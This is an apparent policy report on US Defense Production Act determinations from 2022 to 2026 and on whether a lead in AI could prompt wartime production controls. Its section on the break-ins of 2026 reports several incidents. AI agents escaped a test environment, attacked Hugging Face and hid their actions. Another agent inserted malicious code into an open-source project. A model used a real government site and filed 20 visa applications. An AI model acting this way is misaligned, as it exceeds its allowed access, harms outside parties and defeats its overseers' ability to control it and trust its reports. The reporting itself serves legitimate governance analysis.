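Biden argued that the country needed an industrial base able to meet "the requirements of the clean energy economy." In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2022), which covered heat pumps, he tied this need to national security, a resilient energy sector and the preservation of critical infrastructure. He also found heat pumps "essential to the national defense," in a passage reproduced by the Labor Network for Sustainability, an advocacy group. The Department of Energy listed lower energy costs first among the aims and national security last. That order suggests, but doesn't prove, that defense was more the legal basis for the policy than the reason for it.

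*Why Biden Just Declared Heat Pumps and Solar Panels Essential*, a 2022 commentary in Route Fifty, asked whether such goods were essential to defense, but noted that earlier presidents had used the act to boost fossil fuels. The case for heat pumps is indirect. A house that heats with electricity may burn less gas or oil, leaving more for other uses. But the same argument covers anything that saves fuel, including insulation, which was also on the list.

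These determinations were level 1, and the money came slowly. Later in 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for Title III, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. As of May 2024, nearly two years after the finding, the Energy Department had opened two rounds of funding for heat pump manufacturers, according to the International Energy Agency's *Executive Action to Spur Domestic Clean Energy Manufacturing*. Manufacturers still had to win the money and expand their plants before more heat pumps could reach buyers. The date of a President's finding is therefore a poor guide to how soon production will rise, even though the finding itself can be made in a day.

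The transformer determination matters more for AI. Biden (2022), in *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, justified it with the same opening sentence as the heat pump determination. He signed it nearly six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the government already treated the supply of transformers as a defense problem before AI companies made it worse by rushing to build data centers.

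### The energy determinations of April 2026

President Trump signed five Defense Production Act determinations of his own on April 20, 2026. They cover coal and steady power generation, large energy projects, grid equipment (including transformers), petroleum, and natural gas, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026).

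The determination on the grid covers transformers, power lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel inside transformers. In the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump cited limited domestic capacity, long waits, reliance on imports and too little investment, and concluded that the country was "vulnerable in the event of war, disaster, or economic disruption."

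He then made the three findings that section 303 requires, and in the same document waived the requirement to make them. He based the waiver on the energy emergency he had declared in January 2025 and a new finding that the shortfall would severely impair national defense. The waiver let the Energy Department support one project after another without a new finding for each, and without the notice to Congress and waiting period that section 303 would otherwise impose.

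All five determinations were level 1. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that they do not require companies to do anything. Their main purpose was to release money already set aside in the July 2025 tax and spending law, which included $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act.

In the coal determination, Trump argued that coal plants were needed for military bases, industry and "the high-energy demands of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence," according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026). The grid determination could affect AI companies more directly, since data center developers and utilities replacing worn-out transformers are often waiting for the same factories. If the government guaranteed a loan for a new transformer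 plant, both would wait less once it opened, but the guarantee would not change the order in which a factory serves its customers.

None of this passes the earlier test for a trigger, because the demand for electricity came from an AI boom, not from anyone's lead in AI. Northey and Marshall (2026), in *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*, cited the research firm ClearView Energy Partners, which thought concern over energy prices might explain the timing of the move better than the Iran war did. An unnamed energy industry official told them the administration was using the war to address electricity prices and reliability while AI companies built data centers.

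Some officials may well have wanted more power plants to keep American AI companies ahead of China's. But it would be hard to show that they needed that motive to act on the grid, because Biden had already made a similar finding for transformers in 2022.

### Munitions during the war with Iran

By June 2026 the war with Iran had depleted American missile stocks that were already low after years of military aid to Ukraine and Israel. The Washington Times (2026) reported that members of Congress and defense officials feared the armed forces could run short in a fight with China. If any event short of an attack on the United States could lead a President to compel industry, a wartime missile shortage seems a likely one.

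On June 11 Trump signed a one-page memorandum finding that limited capacity and fragile supply chains might impair the country's ability to produce munitions (Federal Register, 2026). He gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth the power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies under section 708. Trump named no company and set no production quota, as India's World's *What Trump’s Defense Production Act Order Says About America’s Munitions Crunch* points out.

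Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the aim was to let suppliers "essentially collude" without breaking antitrust law. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026), he gave the example of solid rocket motors, which propel many missiles. The Pentagon had for years had too few suppliers, but 10 to 12 companies now wanted to make the motors. Cadenazzi hoped to gather them in one room and ask how the Pentagon should buy from them.

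Suppose three of those companies plan new plants, and all three are counting on the same chemical supplier, which can serve only two. If they compared plans privately, the government might accuse them of dividing up the market. Under a section 708 agreement, they could discover the shortage together, and one of them could look for another supplier before it started building.

Michael Cadenazzi compared the agreements to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which adds to military airlift in a national emergency (Edwards, *Michael Cadenazzi*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that Trump had not detailed how the agreements would go beyond the administration's existing work with contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

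An agreement of this kind neither pays a company nor compels it, so it is milder than level 1. Level 2 was probably already in use, since missiles are an approved program and orders for them normally carry ratings. More ratings would not have helped much, because a rocket motor plant that works mostly for the armed forces has few civilian orders to delay. The Pentagon lacked production capacity, and it was paying for some of that separately. Earlier in the year it had announced a $1 billion investment in a new rocket motor company spun off from the defense firm L3Harris.

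The war was not the only cause of the June memorandum. Cadenazzi said he had been pushing for the agreements for nine months, which means he started around September 2025, months before the attack on Iran.

On February 13, two weeks before the war, Trump had also waived most of section 303's requirements for a long list of military supply chains, in a memorandum in the Federal Register (2026). The waiver covers aircraft, ships, nuclear warheads, satellites, body armor, machine tools, worker training and electronics, including microelectronics. Trump took the categories from a 2018 review of the defense industry. A list this broad looks more like a response to old worries about American manufacturing than preparation for one campaign, though he may have expected a war with Iran when he signed it.

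The February waiver is also the closest of these uses to what a President might do about an AI lead. Trump relied only on a finding that shortfalls would severely impair national defense, not on a declared emergency. If officials now wanted to fund a factory making chips for AI-guided missiles, the waiver would probably cover it. They would need money from Congress but might not need a new finding that a rival's AI systems threatened anyone.

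### Petroleum and the projects of autumn 2026

On October 22, 2026, Trump made his next determination, finding that oil production, refining and logistics were essential to national defense. The findings were worded identically to those in the April petroleum determination, according to National Law Review's *President Finds Petroleum Capacity Essential to National Defense Under the DPA*. The main difference was that he addressed this one to the Secretary of War instead of the Secretary of Energy, so two departments could now finance oil projects on the same basis. He named no projects or sums.

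Oil and diesel prices had surged since the start of the war, and the midterm elections were 12 days away. *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described the prices as a risk for Trump and his party. It also noted that the United States was the world's largest crude oil producer. If the armed forces had been about to run out of fuel, giving their orders priority would have helped them sooner than expanding a refinery.

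By then the Energy Department was spending the $1 billion. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the following commitments:

| Project | Federal support |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| A coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines for Appalachian Power customers in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
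| The Constitution natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Expansion of the Delek oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | No sum announced |

The four known sums total at most $592 million. Without one of the April waivers, spending $425 million on the coal plants to address a single shortfall would probably have required an act of Congress.

These projects are small next to the problems they are supposed to solve. The power line project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. The Tyler refinery handles up to 74,000 barrels of oil a day, about 0.41 percent of American refining capacity, and its expansion will take years, according to *Monthly Energy Watch* (2026) from IADC, a trade association for oil and gas drillers.

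Trump has also given more officials the power to make such commitments. In September he signed the White House order *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call reported that it gave the Interior Secretary authority like the Energy Secretary's to offer financial incentives.

### A low threshold and a small scale

The uses since 2022 compare as follows on the three levels:

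| Date | Use | Money | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Ratings on ordinary defense orders | Normal contract prices | 2 |
| May 2022 | Ratings for formula ingredients | No Title III money | 2 |
| June 2022 | Five clean-energy determinations | $500 million for Title III later that year | 1 |
| February 2026 | Waiver for military supply chains | No sum named | 1 |
| April 2026 | Five energy determinations | Access to a $1 billion fund | 1 |
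| June 2026 | Voluntary agreements on munitions | None | Milder than 1 |
| October 2026 | Petroleum determination | No sum named | 1 |

Two Presidents with very different aims easily connected a product to national defense, then did fairly little with the resulting power. If baby formula and insulation can qualify, so can almost any AI system with a military use. A President who feared a rival's lead could easily make a finding about AI chips. But based on this record, the finding would more likely lead to a loan or a meeting of suppliers than to an order to stop selling chips to civilian customers.

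Average yearly funding for Title III has grown almost eightfold, though. Congress appropriated $952 million in the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the next six, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Much of the increase began with the coronavirus pandemic, which suggests that a large enough shock can lead Congress to spend more on incentives without bringing back the controls of 1942.

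The Korean War led to economy-wide control even though it was fought abroad, while the war with Iran did not. The difference may lie in the size of the Korean buildup, which competed with civilian industry for basic metals. In 2026 the worst military shortages were in products such as interceptors and rocket motors, which consumers do not buy, and rationing steel would not have produced many more of them.

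An AI lead could therefore make economy-wide control more likely only if the response required large amounts of goods civilians also need, such as transformers. The Iran war is also too recent for a firm conclusion, since it was less than eight months old when Trump signed the petroleum determination. By comparison, Roosevelt's government took 16 months after the fall of France to ban copper from most civilian goods.

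### The dispute over what counts as defense

Critics see these uses as an abuse of a law meant for war. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense."

Congress did much of the expanding itself, adding emergency preparedness to the act's definition of national defense in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A gas pipeline fits the act's wording better than baby formula does because it is energy construction.

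The critics have a stronger case when they object to how presidents choose projects. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Northey and Marshall that Trump was abusing emergency powers to promote "politically favored fossil fuel projects." The autumn announcements gave this complaint some support. Republican House members in competitive races attended the events for the pipeline and the power lines, and Vice President Vance announced the refinery project while campaigning for a Senate candidate in Texas. That doesn't prove the projects were poor choices, since any project would have to be in some member's district. But the waivers had removed the requirement to notify Congress, which might have forced the administration to defend each project beforehand.

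Loose findings may also lead the public to discount later ones. If a President someday warns that a rival's AI systems have made American air defenses obsolete, he will have to call more interceptors essential to national defense, the same phrase already used for heat pumps and coal.

Defenders of early use reply that factories take years to build, so a government that waits for a war will start too late. Trump made this point when he warned that the grid was vulnerable in a war. Rich Nolan, head of the National Mining Association, similarly argued that coal secured electricity for everything from the military to AI.

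The history supports the general argument. The plants the government financed in 1940 were opening when the United States entered the war, and the metal stockpiles of the 1950s reduced the need for controls after Sputnik. The munitions shortage of 2026 also supports the argument, because new rocket motor plants would have been more useful if the Pentagon had paid for them several years earlier.

This defense works well for a product that would run short in a war, takes years to make in quantity, and has too few private investors. Rocket motors seem to qualify. Baby formula does not, because the government was responding to an existing shortage unrelated to war. A coal export terminal is doubtful, although the Energy Department described it as strengthening strategic supply chains. The case for electrical transformers is good, which may be why Biden and Trump both declared them essential to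 national defense despite agreeing on little else about energy.

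## When a lead in AI would be seen as a threat

Presidents since 2022 have found it easy to declare a product essential to national defense, but they have rarely had a reason to do much about it afterward. The argument that a lead in AI could supply that reason, without an attack on the United States, has four premises:

1. Officials recognize that one country is ahead.
2. They expect the lead to turn into military power.
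3. They believe that using the lead, or defending against it, will soon require more factory production.
4. They think waiting would be worse than acting.

Someone could accept the first two and still see no need for the Army to rate a single extra order.

### How anyone would know who is ahead

The most public evidence of a lead comes from benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers give to different AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In January 2026 it estimated that since 2023, Chinese developers had taken an average of seven months to match the best American models' scores, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and it doesn't measure how well either country's armed forces use AI.

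Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used ratings from a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. On those ratings, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from about 9 percent in January 2024 to under 2 percent in February 2025. Those figures are now old, and users' preferences are probably a poor guide to whether a model can plan an air campaign.

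Who leads at a given moment can also depend on the index used. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

Politicians may find a public demonstration easier to understand than a score. Sputnik was easy to grasp because amateurs could pick up its signal on their own radios. AI demonstrations are harder to interpret. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an Anthropic mathematician said in November that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while working with Claude. The claim was still unverified. Even if the proof is correct, officials would have to guess how mathematical skill relates to missile capability.

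To learn what companies don't publish, intelligence agencies can count the chips a country buys, photograph its data centers and estimate how much electricity those use. This evidence suggests how large a model the country could train, but not how good the model would be. Smuggling makes the chip count less reliable. A spy could also end the American lead in a day by stealing the weights of the best American model, perhaps without anyone in Washington noticing.

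The most convincing evidence would be a weapon in use, such as a drone that finds its own targets better than any American drone can. But that evidence would come last, after the rival had built a factory to make the weapon. Earlier evidence is easier to dispute, and officials can believe in a lead that doesn't exist, as they did with the missile gap.

However, governments can act on a lead without measuring it precisely. Eisenhower put the ICBM ahead of every other program two years before the Soviet Union successfully tested one. The Defense Production Act also leaves the judgment largely to the President. Uncertainty about the lead is therefore unlikely to prevent a first use of the powers, though it would make measures that civilians notice harder to justify.

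### Whether the lead becomes military power

Some researchers doubt that better AI would change the military balance quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations adopt new methods much more slowly than researchers invent them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

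Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion about armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses electricity as its main historical comparison. Electricity changed warfare gradually, and a country's ability to use it depended on a broad base of industry and skilled workers. If an air force takes five years to adopt a new planning system, a seven-month lead in software explains little of the difference in capability between it and its rival.

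This objection is strong for ships, missiles and most other equipment, but weaker for attacks on computer networks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents needed no new equipment to carry it out. A government might still need months to learn to control such agents before using them against an enemy, but it would not have to wait for new equipment to be manufactured.

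### Whether it needs factories soon

That answer makes the third premise harder to defend. A lead in AI can quickly turn into power that comes from software, but that kind of power depends little on factories. If the power depends on weapons that factories have to build, the lead may disappear before the first one is delivered.

Suppose an American AI model designs a better interceptor today, and the United States needs 18 months to build a production line for it. A rival's model reaches the same level seven months later and produces an equally good design. When the rival gets its first interceptor then depends on how fast the rival can build its own production line.

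| Country | Has the design | Time to build the line | First interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Month 0 | 18 months | Month 18 |
| Rival that builds at the same speed | Month 7 | 18 months | Month 25 |
| Rival that builds faster | Month 7 | 10 months | Month 17 |

A rival that starts building its production line seven months later would still get its interceptors first if it needed only ten months to build the line instead of 18. At the same building speed, it would remain seven months behind. A faster rival is realistic, since China has a much larger manufacturing sector than the United States. Officials who took a software lead seriously would therefore have a good reason to shorten the 18 months, and production incentives could help if they began before the design was ready.

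A rival's lead in software can also create a need for hardware. If AI makes the rival's missiles more accurate, the Army may need more interceptors. If its agents learn to damage power grids, utilities will need spare transformers, because fixing software won't restore a burned-out one. The third premise holds best for defensive goods like these that take a long time to make, and it can hold even if the rival builds nothing new.

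### Whether to wait

The fourth premise concerns the relative risks of acting and waiting. An official who waits six months will know more about the rival and may avoid buying equipment designed for a threat that has since changed. Large orders might also convince the rival that war is coming. But most new production lines take longer than six months to build, and the plants the government financed in 1940 were valuable because it had not waited.

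Whether officials would see a rival's lead as a threat worth acting on depends heavily on how much acting would cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they see a 2 percent chance that the lead will cause a defeat costing the country $1 trillion. Removing that risk entirely would be worth $20 billion, so spending $5 billion on interceptor plants would be worthwhile if it removed more than a quarter of the risk. If rationing metal and stopping car production would cost $300 billion in lost civilian output, the chance of defeat would have to exceed 30 percent to justify those controls, even if they removed the risk completely.

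The calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. Still, it shows why weak evidence of a lead could justify level 1, while level 3 would require officials to think a disaster was fairly likely.

### Being ahead and being behind

The United States is ahead on the public measures, and a President who says the country is winning would have trouble explaining why carmakers must wait for chips. But if officials expect China to catch up in seven months, they may hurry to order new weapons, or to repair weaknesses found with an American model, before China can find the same weaknesses with its own.

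A country that is behind in AI has a clearer motive to use wartime production powers than the leader does, but it may not know how far behind it is. The leader may keep its best model secret, so officials in the trailing country could respond to an eight-month gap as if it were two years, or fail to respond at all.

If the United States fell behind, officials might first try to catch up by getting more chips and electricity to American AI companies, rather than by ordering weapons. Orders meant to help train a larger general-purpose model would be harder to defend in court than orders for interceptors, even if officials thought the model mattered more.

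### What writers on AI have predicted

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would start a national project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He believed that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that officials would not leave it to a start-up once they understood this. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as defense contractors work with the Pentagon, and he expected a huge program to build data centers and power plants. In late 2026 private companies were still running the most advanced AI projects, although his deadline had not yet passed.

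In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American officials consider using the DPA to take data centers from weaker AI companies and give them to the leading one. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the one where the United States slows down, the President does this, and having far more computing capacity lets the leading company spend time on safety without losing its lead over China. In the one where the United States races on, both countries instead let AI systems build robots and factories in special economic zones with little regulation.

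Surprisingly, the slowdown ending is the one that relies on a production law, the Defense Production Act. The Act does not clearly allow what the President does, since it no longer covers requisition. He could perhaps use his allocation power under the Act to give one company first claim on other companies' data center capacity for a defense program.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a country that is falling behind in AI to consider sabotage. It could attack the leading country's computers or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and warn that an openly announced national project would invite such attacks. But they do want the United States to make more AI chips and drones at home, partly because a war over Taiwan could cut off supplies. Production incentives could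 pay for the added manufacturing.

Wang became Meta's chief AI officer after working on that strategy. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams, he warned that upcoming models could improve themselves and speed up weapons research. He asked the industry to prioritize safety and security, which is an argument for restraint more than for wartime production.

The best support for the third premise is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought. They think AI could first raise factory output by directing human workers, perhaps about tenfold within a few years. Later, robots might build more robots with little human help, and total output could double about once a year.

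If both countries started with equal factories whose output doubled every year, a seven-month lead would give the leader about 1.5 times its rival's capacity. But if the rival started with twice as many factories, it would still have more capacity, so a country with a small industrial base could be ahead in AI and behind in production. That possibility would give a government strong reasons to put electricity, machine tools and robots into new factories early. This estimate also depends on robots that can do most factory work, which nobody has yet shown at scale.

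In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation list sudden new weapons, broad shifts in national power and instability as countries race to develop it among the problems. They don't predict mobilization, and advise the government to prepare for several possible futures because nobody knows which of these problems will appear first.

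Most of these writers expect governments to concentrate on laboratories, chips and data centers. Even if they are right about the danger, that effort would look more like the missile program of the 1950s than the rationing of 1942. The main exception is the robot factories Forethought describes, which would need many of the same materials as civilian industry.

### The break-ins of 2026

Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes another case that summer, in which an AI agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project.

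*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

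*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the testing failures to faulty test environments, which the companies could have fixed by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence of the models' ability to escape than the alarm suggested. But agents that can attack an outside company after getting out are still a sign of what a hostile government could do with similar systems.

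No foreign government was behind these incidents, so officials had no adversary to mobilize against. The proposals that followed were mostly about restraint. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released an expert panel's recommendations, which would let state officials shut down a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to contain it. The panel also wanted independent audits and allowed for limits on using AI to design AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

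President Trump told a technology conference in September that fears of AI taking over were "all a hoax." He has resisted tighter regulation partly because he thinks a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. In this debate, the lead over China was therefore a reason to leave American companies alone rather than to direct what they produce.

If Chinese agents had carried out the same attack, many people might have wanted American companies to go faster, whereas an escape at an American company gives people reason to want that company to slow down. The government would also have had a foreign threat to cite in a finding. Its first orders would probably still have been for secure software, computing capacity and replacement equipment, because more missiles would not stop the next intrusion.

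### The Super Intelligence Force

Apart from the voluntary accord AI companies signed in September, the administration's main response was a White House task force named the Super Intelligence Force after Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump announced it on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). He argued being first would help the country deal with risks from its adversaries.

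Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, said the United States was winning and that slowing down would not stop its adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Both officials evidently accept the first premise and think falling behind would be dangerous. But they have used that view to argue against a slowdown, and neither suggested ordering factories to do anything. Even on electricity, which limits how fast companies can expand, Kupor suggested technology companies could supply their own power.

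The AI task force mostly discussed incidents at its first meeting, on October 15. It asked the President's science advisers to study AI risks and promised a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Its three committees cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as Clayton explained in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

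On November 12 officials on the Force recommended that for 12 months agencies limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents, so that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones. This appears to be the only recommendation that had become public by early December. An unnamed official described it to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Bloomberg saw it as a move away from the administration's earlier threats to punish companies for unsafe products.

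The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report would be due around February 12, 2027, if the period began with the first meeting. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Production is not on the list, though the report could still cover it.

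Some members of the Force might favor stronger measures, including Pete Hegseth, who threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and another vice chair, has said he would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. Export controls could stop a company from selling abroad but would not make it produce anything.

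The government has come closest to acting on an AI lead in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secure. On December 2, three federal cybersecurity offices said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expected criminals and American adversaries to get similar AI capabilities eventually and wanted industry to upgrade its systems before then.

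A country with a short lead might sensibly do this. It doesn't fully count as a trigger, because Trump had already ordered a faster move to stronger cryptography in June, but the administration sped up the work as AI improved. The administration is bringing AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers together for the upgrade, though the December statement gives no timetable or technical requirements. Much of the work should be new software, but if banks and power companies all needed new security chips at once, chipmakers might not be able to supply them all. The government could then use priority ratings to put the most important systems first, and the third premise would apply to a real shortage.

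## Consent from Congress, industry and the public

A President can sign a finding quickly, but it achieves little without the consent of Congress, companies and the public. In late 2026 Congress was willing to extend the Defense Production Act for a few months at a time but had not agreed on funding for a large expansion of defense production, and nobody had yet asked the public to give anything up.

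### An act that keeps expiring

Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Two of the more recent renewals lasted five and six years. When the second of them ran out on September 30, 2025, members were still arguing about how broad the act should be, and most of its powers lapsed until November. Congress has since renewed it three times, always briefly:

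| Congress acted in | Type of law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Government funding law | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Annual defense policy law | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Stopgap funding law | December 11, 2026 |

President Trump signed the most recent of these laws on September 2, Mondaq reported, so the act did not lapse at the end of that month. The law only replaced one date with another in the U.S. Code. The same wording had appeared a month earlier in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

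The Senate passed the stopgap law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These margins are a poor measure of support for production powers because the law also kept the whole government open and extended programs for grain inspection, flood insurance and African trade. Hardly anyone would have voted against it over one sentence about the DPA.

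Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had asked for funding through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A new funding law would not automatically renew the DPA, which has its own expiry date. Congress would have to include another extension in that law or put one in the annual defense policy bill, as it did in 2025. Without an extension, most of the act would lapse again after December 11.

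A lapse does limited damage because orders already placed stay in force. Suppose the Army gives the circuit-board factory a rated order on December 10, and the act expires the next day. The factory must still fill that order first, and the car company whose boards arrive late cannot sue the factory for putting the Army ahead. But the Army could not put a rating on a new contract on December 14. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a guide to the 2025 lapse by the law firm Haynes Boone, adds that agencies could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts that allow further orders. Voluntary agreements under section 708 would also survive, so the munitions companies could keep meeting.

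The previous lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the whole Gulf War with most of the act expired. Officials could use other laws, including the 1948 seizure statute. A long lapse would still be a nuisance, because agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year, according to a Government Accountability Office count that Haynes Boone cites.

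The short renewals matter more for a response to an AI lead than for routine buying. A program to expand missile or chip production would take years, and under the recent pattern the President would have to ask Congress to renew the underlying powers every few months. Opponents could demand conditions for the next extension or let the powers expire, without needing the votes to repeal them.

Short extensions give members time to work out changes, and some want the act to do more. The Congressional Research Service lists one bill that would add housing to the definition of national defense and others that would stop the President from denying Title III money to companies because they work with fossil fuels. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to 2031 and set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense. Members seem to disagree more about which industries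 the act should help than about whether it should exist.

### The money

The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for fiscal 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, the request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. None of these three amounts is for AI, though the military would need all three kinds of goods to arm itself against a rival's AI-guided weapons.

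The request is 30 times the $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025, which officials can use until September 30, 2027, according to Roll Call. It is also more than twice the Congressional Research Service's total for all DPA activities since fiscal 2020, which is at least $13.1 billion. That total includes $10 billion for the pandemic, which probably explains why it is so much higher than the figure from Taxpayers for Common Sense given earlier.

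The act also limits how much uncommitted money the DPA Fund, the Treasury account that pays for production incentives, can carry over at the end of each fiscal year. The limit is $750 million, not counting money Congress provided that year. Suppose Congress gave the fund the full $30.4 billion and officials signed contracts for $20 billion by September 30, 2027. The fund could keep the other $10.4 billion because Congress had provided it that year. If $4 billion of it was still uncommitted a year later, $3.25 billion would go back to the Treasury.

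Congress can therefore still make a very large appropriation, but the limit prevents the Pentagon from building up a large reserve to spend when a rival's AI systems suddenly improve. Officials would have to sign contracts before they knew much about the threat, or ask Congress for more money once it appeared. In 2024, the Pentagon proposed a limit of $1 billion, and H.R. 7688 would set it at $2 billion.

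The September stopgap law that extended the DPA also made it harder to expand weapons production. Such laws generally continue last year's spending, and this one barred the Pentagon from using the money to start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress made an exception, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. If last year's budget paid for 40 missiles a month, the Pentagon could not use stopgap money to buy 60. It could still give its circuit-board orders a priority rating, but it had no money to order boards for the extra 20 missiles.

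Congress made some exceptions to the general ban, including up to $2.85 billion for national security systems and several sums for ships already under construction. The White House also wanted the next stopgap to allow more munitions production, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress had left the ban in place even though American missile stocks were low from the war with Iran, which suggests that an AI lead alone might do little to speed up the budget.

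### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. By November 12 they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with the independents who vote with them, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They take control on January 3, 2027.

The largest immediate effect is on money. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wanted $1.1 trillion through ordinary spending bills, which need some Democratic votes in the Senate. It wanted another $350 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. That second request held much of what a production buildup would need:

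- $113 billion for factories and other defense industrial capacity
- $53.6 billion for drones
- $47 billion for munitions

These figures come from Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. It describes Republicans as divided over whether to pass the $350 billion before they lose control. Trump urged the Senate to move "IMMEDIATELY," but Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defense spending, saw no path for the bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. From January, Republicans will need Democratic votes to pass such a bill.

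Democrats will not control production policy alone either. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. On the November 12 count, Democrats were 35 votes short of an override in the House and 12 short in the Senate. They can refuse money and hold up a renewal of the DPA, but they would need many Republican votes to forbid a particular use of it while Trump was President. He could keep signing findings and rating orders as long as the act remained in force.

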